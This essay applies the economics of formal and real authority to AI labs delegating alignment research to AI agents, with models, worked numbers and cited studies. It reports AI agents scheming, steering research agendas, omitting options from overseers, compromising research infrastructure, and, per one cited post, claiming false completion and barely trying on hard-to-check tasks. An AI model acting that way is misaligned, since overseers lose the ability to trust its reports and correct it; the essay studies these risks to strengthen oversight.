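# Formal and real authority when AI systems do alignment research

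## Plans to hand alignment research to AI, and the two kinds of authority

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Much of it happens at the companies that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies plan to hand a growing share of it to AI systems. People would keep the right to accept or reject the AI's work, but that right does not guarantee control. Economists who study firms call the recognised right to make or overturn a decision *formal authority*. They call effective control over the outcome *real authority*, whoever holds the right. A manager can hold formal authority over a decision that a subordinate makes in practice.

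### What alignment researchers do

Developers make a modern AI system by repeating a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing hardware, not by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can fully describe how the resulting system works as a whole. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls AI "grown more than designed". Pachocki defines alignment as getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and sees generalisation as the main difficulty. A system that behaved well in training may meet a situation unlike any it trained on, and its developers cannot be sure how it will act.

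Some alignment research looks like ordinary engineering. One example is training a chatbot not to agree with users when they are wrong, a fault called sycophancy, without making it worse at other things. Public benchmarks measure sycophancy, so a researcher can try a training method and check whether the score improves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on faults of this kind.

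It is harder to design an experiment that would reveal whether a model is honest. Existing honesty tests cannot show that the experiment is a good one, because those tests may miss something. And before a lab uses a new model, someone has to read, say, ten studies that each offer some evidence of its safety, and judge from all of them how safe it is.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes direct work on a particular system, empirical research (designing and running experiments), and conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it). Choosing a benchmark counts as conceptual research in this scheme, although experimenters currently do it as they go and often find it the hardest part of the job.

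The most important feature of a task for questions of authority is how well people can judge the result. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

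Fuzziness causes little trouble when people can still judge the result reliably. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but anyone can recognise one. The tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise* are a bigger problem, because they are fuzzy and human judgement of the result is also systematically flawed. Hiring more reviewers would average out random errors, but systematic errors go in the same direction for every reviewer, so a larger panel would mostly repeat them.

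Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light must travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That delay did little harm, but if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, their lab may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

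By this standard, the sycophancy task is near the crisp end, at least once people agree that the benchmark measures the right thing. The honesty experiment and the reading of ten studies are near the hard-to-supervise end.

### Why labs want AI to do it

The usual reason for handing alignment research to AI is that it may otherwise fall behind capability research. AI systems already do much of the research that makes AI more capable. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If capability research speeds up like this while alignment research stays at human speed, there will be less time to make each new system safe. Anthropic makes the same case for automation in *Automated researchers can reliably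 mitigate alignment failures* (2026), its summary of the study by Chen and colleagues. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

Researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. On this view, labs need AI systems to do alignment research for their insight as well as their speed.

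The argument from pace has a weakness, which Lermen (2026) points out in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*: capability research has clean metrics, and alignment research mostly does not. AI systems improve fastest where their performance can be scored, so automation may speed up capability research more and widen the gap it was meant to close. Anthropic's own researchers accept part of this, writing in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that alignment often involves fuzzier problems than capability research and that the bottleneck could move from having ideas to evaluating them. Cotton-Barratt adds that the skills AI needs for empirical alignment work overlap so heavily with those for capability research that automation of this work will probably arrive without any special push.

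The case for automation looks strong for sycophancy-like tasks, but it is much weaker for judgements about whether a system is safe to use, which people most want done well.

### From Superalignment to agent N+1

OpenAI made automation the centre of a research programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Leike, then head of alignment. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, and gave itself four years. Sutskever and Leike assumed that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so training methods that depend on human judgement will eventually fail. They therefore proposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable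 systems step by step.

The plan then depends on the alignment of that first automated researcher. Sutskever and Leike planned to train it using *scalable oversight*, methods that help people, usually with AI assistance, judge work they could not judge unaided. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their checks caught them. A footnote added that, to succeed, the team would also have to produce evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

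Leike expected AI to take over the work task by task, rather than a person's whole job at once. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, he said that people would concentrate on the tasks they had not yet handed over, and that the aim should be to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks. If human time is the limit, output can rise about a hundredfold when people still do one task in a hundred, and about a thousandfold when they do one in a thousand. Every remaining human check uses some of that limited time and holds up the rest of the work.

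By 2026 the idea had a more definite shape. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a programme that draws on several published proposals, though it is not the official plan of any one lab. They treat AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last, and number them. A round goes like this:

1. Many copies of agent N work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, agent N+1.
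2. The researchers combine their evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely agent N+1 is to be unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the probability that agent N+1 is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), given the evidence. It may take the form of a structured argument, a risk report or one person's judgement.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the lab deploys agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will assess agent N+2.

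With each round, people hand more of the work to AI. The plan requires that the first agent, agent 0, is not scheming. Its proponents hope that the gap between one agent and the next stays small enough for the older agent to handle the research.

It also requires the assessments to be right many times in a row. Suppose that each assessment, given that all the earlier ones were correct, has a 2% chance of passing a scheming agent. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The 2% is only an illustration, but the risk builds up in the same way at any nonzero rate. If agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, an overseer who approves it is also relying on her own future ability to check it. Bowkis and colleagues want the assessment in such cases to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research as well.

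In the early stage of the programme, the AI agents optimise against measures that people have chosen, build test environments and watch other models for misbehaviour. People set the targets and weigh the evidence. They ask whether a result will hold outside the experiment, and whether a better score reflects better alignment or a model that has learned to game the test. The agents still make small judgements all the time. An agent that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, and how to interpret and present the result. These choices affect what people can later conclude.

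In the late stage, the agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success. They also increasingly write the safety assessments, using concepts that grow less familiar to people. People evaluate the output, steer at a high level and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a research grant. The comparison is apt but not very reassuring, because although a funder can always refuse the next grant, it did not run the experiments and knows mainly what the grantees chose to report.

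### Formal and real authority

The distinction between the two kinds of authority comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They describe a *principal*, for whom someone does the work, and an *agent*, who does it and may want something different. Their principals include boards of directors and thesis advisors; the matching agents are managers and students. In a lab the principal is the *overseer*, the person or group with the right to accept or reject the AI's research. The agent in the economists' sense is the *automated alignment researcher*, an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments. (Computer scientists also call such a system an "agent", but they mean only that it acts on its own over many steps.)

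Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, even though they own the company. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often *rubber-stamp* their divisions' projects, approving them without knowing enough to judge them. At each level, the superior has the right to say no, but the people below largely decide what happens.

In Aghion and Tirole's account, a principal can always reverse her subordinate's decision. She lets it stand if he is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart, because overruling him without knowing what he knows would risk a worse choice, not because she is lazy. Getting involved late can have the same effect. Directors who wait for the annual report, or outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the thesis, usually have little option but to approve what they receive.

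Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms, so applying their analysis to AI labs is an inference. Their agents care about perks, careers and avoiding effort, and none of these motives obviously carries over to an AI system. The difference in knowledge does carry over, and so does the possibility that the agent's aims differ from the overseer's, in this case because of the AI's training. Calling the overseer "the principal" is also a simplification, since she answers to a company whose decisions affect a public that has no say in them.

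In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite Aghion and Tirole on the tendency of principals to approve what agents propose. They warn that formal human authorisation may not guarantee that a human makes the decision. They divide the handover of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and judge that the handover of decision-making is the least advanced.

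### The decisions at stake

Six decisions in an alignment programme matter most for who is in control.

- The research agenda: which questions to study, and how much computing power each one gets. Bowkis and colleagues count this steering among the hard-to-supervise tasks. A misaligned agent that controlled it, Pistillo and colleagues warn, could push a company towards the kinds of AI model that people would find hardest to monitor.
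- The measure of success: what score or test will stand in for "aligned". Any flaw in the measure spreads to all the later research that optimises against it.
- Acceptance of a result: whether a finding is sound enough to build on and to enter the overall safety assessment.
- Training of the successor: which data, rewards and safety techniques go into agent N+1, and whether to commit to an expensive training run at all.
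- Release, which includes use inside the company. In the scheme above, internal release amounts to appointing agent N+1 to the research staff.
- Stopping: whether to pause a training run, shut down agents or withdraw a model. OpenAI faced this decision in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

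Labs say that people still hold these rights. OpenAI says its people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Anthropic describes a narrower role for people in *When AI builds itself*, which says their remaining advantage lies in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The company estimates that its model Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research and development.

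These are statements about formal authority, and the six decisions are not independent of each other. An overseer may keep the right to release agent N+1 long after AI agents have taken over choosing the measure and sifting the results. She then relies on evidence the agents selected, a test they designed and a report they wrote. If she would have signed any competent-looking report, her approval had very little influence on the outcome. A lab can put a person's name beside each of the six decisions, but that doesn't establish who really makes them.

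## How a better-informed subordinate comes to decide

Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model of how real authority passes to a subordinate, with one principal, one agent and one decision. They used it to work out how much effort each party will put into learning, and who will then decide in practice. They found that a principal can benefit from losing some control. That result depends on how human subordinates behave when their boss leaves them alone, so it may not hold for AI.

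### Projects, payoffs and knowledge

The principal can carry out at most one project from a list of three or more. Each project would bring her some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as perks, useful experience or an easier job. At the start neither of them knows which project brings what, so all the projects look alike. Doing nothing gives both parties zero. For each party, the list contains at least one project so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

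In an alignment lab, the list might be of possible experiments to test whether a model is honest. The overseer wants the most informative one. What an AI agent gains from the choice is less clear, but training may have given it a tendency to favour some experiments, such as those that usually produce a tidy result. Treating that tendency as the agent's private benefit is an inference.

The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal can expect αB, where the share α is the *congruence* of their aims. Likewise, the agent can expect βb if the principal's favourite goes ahead. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1.

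Congruence is easiest to picture when only two projects are serious candidates. The principal gets B from one and nothing from the other, and the agent gets b from one and nothing from the other. Then α is the chance that both favour the same project. With α = 0.6, the agent's favourite gives the principal B six times in ten and nothing the other four times.

The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns in the same way, with probability e. The effort this takes is written g_P(E) for the principal and g_A(e) for the agent. A small chance of success takes almost no effort, but the effort required rises ever more steeply as the chance grows, so neither can be certain of success. In the basic version the agent earns a fixed wage, so the principal cannot use a bonus to get a better choice.

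Events run in this order:

1. The principal decides who will hold the formal right to choose.
2. Both parties investigate separately.
3. The party without the right reports as much or as little as it likes of what it has learned.
4. The holder of the right picks a project, or none.

The report in step 3 can contain *hard information*, which the receiver can check immediately and without effort, or *soft information*, which she must take on trust. A proof that a computer can verify is close to hard information, while an agent's opinion that an experiment would expose a dishonest model is soft.

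### Why an uninformed principal approves

Suppose the principal keeps the formal right to decide. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent proposes. If neither has learned them, no project goes ahead, because the agent would rather admit his ignorance than propose a project that might turn out badly for him.

That leaves the case where only the agent knows. He proposes his favourite. The principal could turn it down and do nothing, which brings her zero. She could turn it down and pick something else, but the other projects still look alike to her and one of them may be a disaster. If she approves, she can expect αB, which is more than zero. So she approves, and she does so whether his information is hard or soft. (If his favourite might do her serious harm, refusing would become a real option.)

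Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E).

The first term covers the cases in which she knows and gets her best outcome. The second covers those in which only the agent knows and she approves his choice. The third subtracts the disutility of her investigation. The agent's payoff, Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e), has the same form. He has real authority when he knows and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

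### How much each party learns

Each party goes on investigating until a little more would cost as much as it brings. For the principal this point comes where

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E).

The right-hand side is the cost of making E slightly larger. The left-hand side is the value to her of knowing, which is the difference between the B she gets if she knows and the αeB she can expect from relying on the agent if she doesn't. She therefore has less reason to find out for herself when the agent is more capable (higher e) or more congruent (higher α).

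For the agent the condition is

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e).

The subordinate's research affects the choice only when the principal does not know the answer, because otherwise she ignores it. The more she investigates, the less his own work is worth to him, so he works harder when she investigates less. This extra effort is the *initiative effect*.

In Aghion and Tirole's initiative model, more checking by the supervisor weakens the agent's incentive to look for good options. Nobody knows beforehand which choice is right, and checking makes the agent's discoveries redundant. They contrast this with models of monitoring, such as a tax office looking for cheats or a firm looking for embezzlers. There everyone knows in advance what counts as misbehaviour, and more checking makes people behave better, as most people expect.

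### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers, which are not from Aghion and Tirole's article, shows how these forces combine. Let B = b = 1 and α = 0.6, and let the principal's cost be c_P·E²/2 and the agent's e²/2. Quadratic costs simplify the article's assumptions because they stay finite even at certainty, where the original model makes the marginal cost infinite.

The two conditions become 1 − 0.6e = c_P·E and 1 − E = e. With c_P = 2, the solution is E = 0.29 and e = 0.71. The agent decides with probability 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.51. The principal gets 0.29 from her own choices and 0.31 from the proposals she approves, and pays 0.08 for her research, which leaves 0.51. (That her payoff equals the agent's chance of deciding is a coincidence of these numbers.)

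Suppose the subject becomes harder for her to understand, and c_P rises to 4. She investigates much less, with E down to 0.12, and the agent decides 78% of the time. Yet her payoff rises to 0.56, because the agent sees that she is now less likely to overrule him and raises his effort from 0.71 to 0.88. If he had kept his effort at 0.71, the added difficulty would have lowered her payoff to 0.47.

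This works only if his proposals are good enough. With α = 0.2, the same rise in her costs again makes him work harder, but each proposal she approves brings her only 0.2 on average. Her payoff falls from 0.31 to 0.25. She breaks even on this rise in costs at a congruence of about 0.41.

| Congruence α | Agent's effort | Principal's cost c_P | E | e | Agent decides, (1 − E)e | Principal's payoff |
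|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | responds | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | responds | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | responds | 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | responds | 4 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | fixed at 0.9 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | fixed at 0.9 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

### Handing over the right itself

So far the principal has kept the right to decide and merely failed to use it. She could also give it away in step 1. An agent who knows the payoffs then picks his favourite and she cannot stop him. If only she knows, she suggests her own favourite and he accepts it. Her payoff becomes eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E), and the two conditions change to

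(1 − e)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e).

Once the principal formally delegates a decision to her subordinate, her knowledge helps her only when he has none, so she investigates less. He investigates more, because she can no longer override what he finds. Aghion and Tirole see this extra initiative as one of the two main reasons to delegate formally. The drawback is that she loses control, both because she has no veto and because she pays less attention.

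If neither party changed its effort, transferring the formal right to decide would change few decisions. The transfer can change a decision only when both parties know the payoffs, which has probability Ee. In the example with α = 0.6 and c_P = 2, both know them about 20% of the time and disagree in 40% of those cases, so the transfer alone would change about 8% of decisions. Most of its effect comes from how the parties change their effort once they know who has the final say.

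If the principal gives the agent the right to decide and costs are quadratic, the agent learns the payoffs for certain and the principal stops investigating, so her payoff is α. This is more than the 0.51 she gets by keeping the right when α = 0.6, but less than the 0.31 she gets by keeping it when α = 0.2. With the costs that Aghion and Tirole assume, neither effort reaches its limit, but the agent still investigates more and the principal less.

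A referee for Aghion and Tirole's article objected that delegation may reduce the agent's effort if he already knows of one option that suits him and harms the principal. Once he has the right to decide, he can choose that option without investigating anything. Aghion and Tirole reply that a sensible contract would rule the option out in advance, or add a veto for such cases. The objection seems relevant to AI research, where an agent might have a familiar experiment that always yields a presentable result, and its overseer might not know which experiment to rule out.

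Their other main reason to delegate is that employees value running their own affairs, and will accept lower pay or give up control elsewhere in return. This reason has no obvious counterpart for an AI agent, which is not paid and cannot resign.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent starts work without asking and the principal can stop him later at some loss to herself. She will do so only if the damage exceeds that loss, so she keeps a say only in large matters. A lab that lets agents launch experiments without approval, while someone keeps the ability to shut them down, has roughly this arrangement. How much control this gives the lab depends on how much it would lose from a shutdown.

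### An agent that works equally hard either way

In the worked example, the principal gains from knowing less because the agent works harder when he expects to get his way. An AI agent may instead do only as much work as its operator pays for. If the agent's effort e stays at 0.9 whatever the overseer does, and α = 0.6 as before, the overseer's payoff falls from 0.59 to 0.57 when c_P rises from 2 to 4.

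The algebra is simple enough to show why it must fall. With e fixed, and with the overseer choosing the best E for herself, her payoff is

αe + (1 − αe)²/(2c_P).

The first term, 0.54 here, is what she would get by approving everything unread, and the second is what her own investigation adds. Her costs appear only in the second term, so a rise in them can only lower her payoff. The drop in the example is small because blind approval of a fairly congruent agent already gives her most of the payoff she can get. With α = 0.2, blind approval gives her only 0.18, and the same rise in costs lowers her payoff from 0.35 to 0.26.

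When the agent's effort is fixed, the overseer also cannot increase it by giving the agent the formal right. If the overseer with c_P = 2 hands over that right, her payoff falls from 0.59 to 0.54 because she loses her veto. Handing it over lowers her payoff at any congruence below 1. This result is an inference from the model, and Aghion and Tirole do not derive it.

An agent can gain real authority just by becoming more competent. With c_P = 2 and α = 0.6, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the overseer's best choice of E from 0.35 to 0.23, and the agent's chance of deciding rises from about a third to more than two thirds. The overseer's payoff also rises, from 0.42 to 0.59, so she is right to check less at each step. She can lose most of her control this way even if nobody deceives her and she is not careless.

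This assumes that she knows α, which is a strong assumption in alignment research, where people are trying to find out whether an AI system's aims match theirs. If she believes α is 0.6 and it is really 0.2, she will choose E = 0.23 and expect a payoff of 0.59, but her true expected payoff is 0.32. She may see nothing wrong with any single approval, because she approves proposals exactly when she cannot judge them.

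### Does an AI try harder when it expects to decide?

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI to this model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that AI systems have no significant effort costs beyond the cost of developing them, and their AI learns the payoffs with a fixed probability. But it works on the principal's side, and the subordinate whose effort can vary is a human.

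In Athey and colleagues' model, the initiative effect still applies to the human. As the AI gets better, the human's own research matters less often, and they may "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the AI the right to decide makes this worse, so a principal can prefer a worse AI, or none. With the quadratic costs that the paper tries out, and a congruence of 0.8 between the principal and the human, an AI with the right to decide has to learn the payoffs at least 75% of the time to be better than no AI.

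A lab's human researchers could end up in that position if AI agents make most of the choices around them. They might then stop learning what they would need to know to overrule an agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly likens the human's loss of effort to the problem of scalable oversight.

The evidence on AI systems' own effort is indirect. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, offered models tips or threatened them, and found no meaningful effect on difficult academic benchmarks. Scores on individual questions sometimes changed a lot, but unpredictably. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models on 60 checkable personal-assistant tasks, for a total of 240 runs. Incentive language in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing how computing resources were allocated raised success on the hardest group of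 tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

Both experiments fit the idea that the operator sets an AI's effort, mostly by paying for it. But they do not settle the question, because neither varied the agent's chance of being overruled, which is what matters in Aghion and Tirole's model. Su also argues that something counts as an incentive only if it depends on verified results and enters into the agent's choices, and a tip promised in a prompt does neither.

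There is some evidence of the opposite response. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes extensive work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, and they tended to skip the parts where success was hard to check. On conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, they seemed to "barely try at all". The author suspects that training rewarded this behaviour because the graders, human or automated, could not detect it on hard-to-check tasks.

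This is one person's experience with models that newer ones have since replaced, on tasks chosen to push them to their limits. The author gave about a 70% chance that these particular faults would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar faults were very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree. If the account is right, such an agent behaves more like the taxpayer in a monitoring model than the manager in Aghion and Tirole's, because it does less where checking is weak. In the running example, suppose the rise in c_P from 2 to 4 also lowered the agent's effort from 0.9 to 0.8. The overseer's payoff would fall from 0.59 to 0.51, a much larger loss than when the agent's effort stayed at 0.9.

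Even among people, the initiative effect does not always hold. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, start from Apple, where Steve Jobs once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box and designers often said that they found his constant interventions motivating. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal's knowledge replaces the agent's. Orzach and Quist's model combines the two, so that the agent comes up with an idea and the principal investigates what it is worth to each of them. Her investigation encourages him if the ideas she rejects would, on average, have hurt him too, and discourages him if he would have gained from most of them.

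An overseer who stops a badly designed experiment before an agent spends a week on it is doing the first kind of work. Whether this makes an AI try harder is unknown, but it could improve the research even if the AI's effort stays the same. On present evidence, a lab should not count on less interference to make AI agents do better research. It can get more effort from them by buying more computing time, without the overseer giving up anything, so the case for light supervision has to rest on the human time it saves.

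### Approving drafts and choosing from menus

Researchers have begun to apply the distinction between formal and real authority to AI in ordinary companies. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) look at managers who sign off documents drafted by AI. The managers keep the right to approve, but Wiles and colleagues argue that calling the AI an "employee" may shift real authority to it by making managers more ready to rely on its work and less willing to check it.

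To test the idea, the researchers gave human resources and finance managers five documents with planted errors, and told different groups that a tool, an AI team member or a human had produced them. According to *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass's public account of the study, the groups hardly differed overall. But among managers whose companies already had AI "employees", those who thought an AI team member had written the documents checked them 16% less intensively than those who thought a tool had. This is weak evidence, because the difference appeared in one subgroup and the whole sample showed nothing significant. Still, the documents were identical, so the label could change only the reader's effort, which is E in Aghion and Tirole's model.

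Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, notes in *Behavioural feasible set* that companies use AI to sort incoming cases, suggest courses of action and summarise long documents. He argues that a system that lists the options and describes the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even though managers still sign every decision. This influence is harder to see than that of a single draft, where the manager at least knows what she is approving.

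Suppose an overseer wants to test a model for honesty, and an AI agent thinks of six experiments but shows her only three. She studies all three carefully, finds flaws in two and chooses the third. She has used her own judgment, but if the most revealing experiment was among those the agent left out, the agent had already made the most important part of the decision.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the agent may report only some of what he knows. This doesn't harm an informed principal in the model, because she learns about every project, including those he doesn't report. A real overseer usually learns only about the options she is shown. Her E can be close to 1 for those experiments and 0 for the rest, so a lab that measured only how well she judged the options presented to her would greatly overestimate her control. An agent could leave out options without any hidden aim, simply because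 its training had made it slow to consider them.

Park also tested how easily a model changes its recommendation. Each of 20 business dilemmas offered a cautious option, such as halting a food factory when contamination is rising but still within legal limits, and a commercially attractive one. Park then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. A small OpenAI model switched away from the cautious option in 15 of 60 cases, and a small Anthropic model in 1 of 60. An open model from Meta switched in 20 of 30 cases before its developers trained it to follow instructions and behave well, and in 5 of 57 afterwards.

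People may want an AI adviser to be stubborn about food safety. Park wrote both options in each dilemma, so the test shows how firmly the models held to a recommendation, but not which options they would have proposed themselves. It does show that developers can set a system's leanings in training and that a user may then be unable to change them by explaining her situation.

Park calls the resulting arrangement "stacked delegation", in which a company delegates its judgement to an AI system whose limits another company has set. A lab that trains its own models can retrain a research agent if it notices that the agent's suggestions seem too narrow. A university or government institute that does alignment research with a lab's model cannot retrain it. The institution can reject any experiment the model proposes, but the lab's training choices have already influenced which experiments it sees.

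## When an overseer who cannot check should accept, refuse or set limits

In the basic model of formal and real authority, an uninformed principal approves whatever the agent proposes because, when only two projects are serious candidates, the agent's favourite at worst brings her no benefit. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that her helplessness follows from the payoffs they chose. In an alignment lab, however, a wrong approval may do real damage.

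Suppose an AI agent proposes a new method for training the next model and reports that the method makes models more honest. The overseer cannot judge the report. If the method is sound, she gains B over keeping the old one by adopting it. If it is unsound, perhaps because it teaches models to hide their dishonesty better, she loses L by adopting it.

### When a wrong approval does damage

Let p be the probability that the method is sound, given everything the overseer knows, including the fact that the agent chose to propose it. Approval brings her pB − (1 − p)L on average, and refusal brings zero. She should therefore accept only if

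p > L/(B + L).

In the basic model L is zero, so any p is high enough. With B = 1 and L = 99, p must be above 0.99. If an agent's proposals are sound nine times in ten, approving them unread would lose her 9 per proposal on average, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9.

A good enough check can make up the difference. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposals are sound, that every sound proposal passes the check, and that at least 99% of the proposals that pass must be sound. Then at most nine bad proposals can pass, so the check has to catch about 91% of the bad ones. If it rejected a fifth of the sound proposals, only seven bad ones could pass with the remaining 720, and it would have to catch about 93%.

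| Damage L, with B = 1 | Probability of soundness needed | Share of bad results a check must catch if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 9 | 0.9 | none (she breaks even) |
| 99 | 0.99 | 91% |
| 999 | 0.999 | 99.1% |

If her only check falls short of the required rate, it is worth nothing to her, because she should still refuse every proposal, as she would with no check. If it catches 85% of bad results, 15% of them pass, and she loses about 0.6 per proposal by approving everything that passes. If it catches 95%, she gains about 0.4 per proposal. Two checks that each catch 70% would also be enough if they miss different mistakes. The rate has to hold for the mistakes this agent makes, which may be harder to spot than the ones people plant in a test.

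Nobody can estimate L for a flawed training method with much confidence, and a tenfold error in L moves the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 or 0.999. An overseer who doesn't understand a method also can't tell whether she is 99% or 99.9% sure of it. When the possible damage is very large, the formula is mostly a reason not to rely on her general impression of the agent.

The threshold also varies from one decision to the next. An overseer might sensibly let an agent choose the software for an experiment but not the training method. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) studies when a principal should be willing to let an agent make every decision. If they share the same values, she must completely trust its beliefs, and if their values differ, the difference must be tiny. The requirement is looser for a particular range of problems, where the choice depends on expected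 value and can favour a capable but misaligned agent over a perfectly aligned one that can do less.

### What it costs to refuse

So far, refusing has cost the overseer nothing. Suppose instead that it costs her R, perhaps because the lab would miss a deadline or fall behind a competitor. She should now accept if

p > (L − R)/(B + L).

When p = 0.9, she loses 9 by approving the proposal unread. If R is above 9, she loses more by refusing, so she approves even though she knows the proposal falls far short of the standard she would like to apply. She still has the formal right to refuse, but the agent gets its way every time.

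The old training method may also be risky. If it has a one-in-ten chance of causing the same damage of 99, her expected loss from keeping it is 9.9, and the doubtful new method is less bad. A safe refusal would then mean not training the model at all, which would be far more expensive for the lab than keeping the old method. A lab that wants its overseers to be able to refuse therefore has to keep an acceptable alternative available and be ready to bear the expense of using it.

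Refusing may become harder over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies the theory of principals and agents to public administration. It argues that once AI has replaced human experts, a government finds it hard to take the work back because it has lost the skills and invested in the new arrangement. An alignment team that has stopped developing training methods itself would be in a similar position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action.

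An overseer who can tolerate the consequences of refusing can use the threat of refusal to get information. In the footnote already mentioned, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm the principal. If the agent has hard information, the principal can refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. She then approves his choice, still without knowing which of the remaining projects suits her best.

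The overseer could refuse to approve the training method without evidence that models trained with it do not become better at concealment. An agent that wants approval and has such evidence will produce it. She would learn only that the method is not dangerous, but that might be all she needs. The threat to refuse fails if R is above 9, because the agent can then expect approval without producing anything. It also fails if no such evidence exists or if she couldn't check it. An agent that needs her approval also has a reason to propose whatever looks best to her, even when a proposal that looks worse would be better for both of them.

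### Ways to use what the agent knows

Many decisions are about degree. Suppose the overseer has accepted that the new training method is safe enough to use and must now decide how strongly to apply it. The best setting for her, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, though higher settings are possible. The agent knows θ and she does not. Her loss is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and θ, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The agent always prefers θ + 0.1, and the overseer knows about this bias.

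Economists have studied this case closely, because it is simple enough to solve and still shows how much the arrangement matters.

If the overseer decides alone, her best choice is 0.5, the average of θ. Her expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

**She listens, then decides.** If she believed the agent, it would add 0.1 to every report. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the agent would exaggerate further, and precise reports would become worthless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the agent can still convey some information. In effect, it reports only which of several intervals contains θ.

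In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, Wolitzky (2024) works out where the intervals must end. At a boundary the agent has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, so each interval is longer than the one before by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, only two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The overseer responds with their midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. If θ is exactly 0.3, the agent would like 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. An interval of length ℓ contributes ℓ³/12 to the overseer's expected loss, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

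**She delegates fully.** The agent sets the dial at θ + 0.1, so the setting is always off by 0.1 and she loses 0.1², or 0.010.

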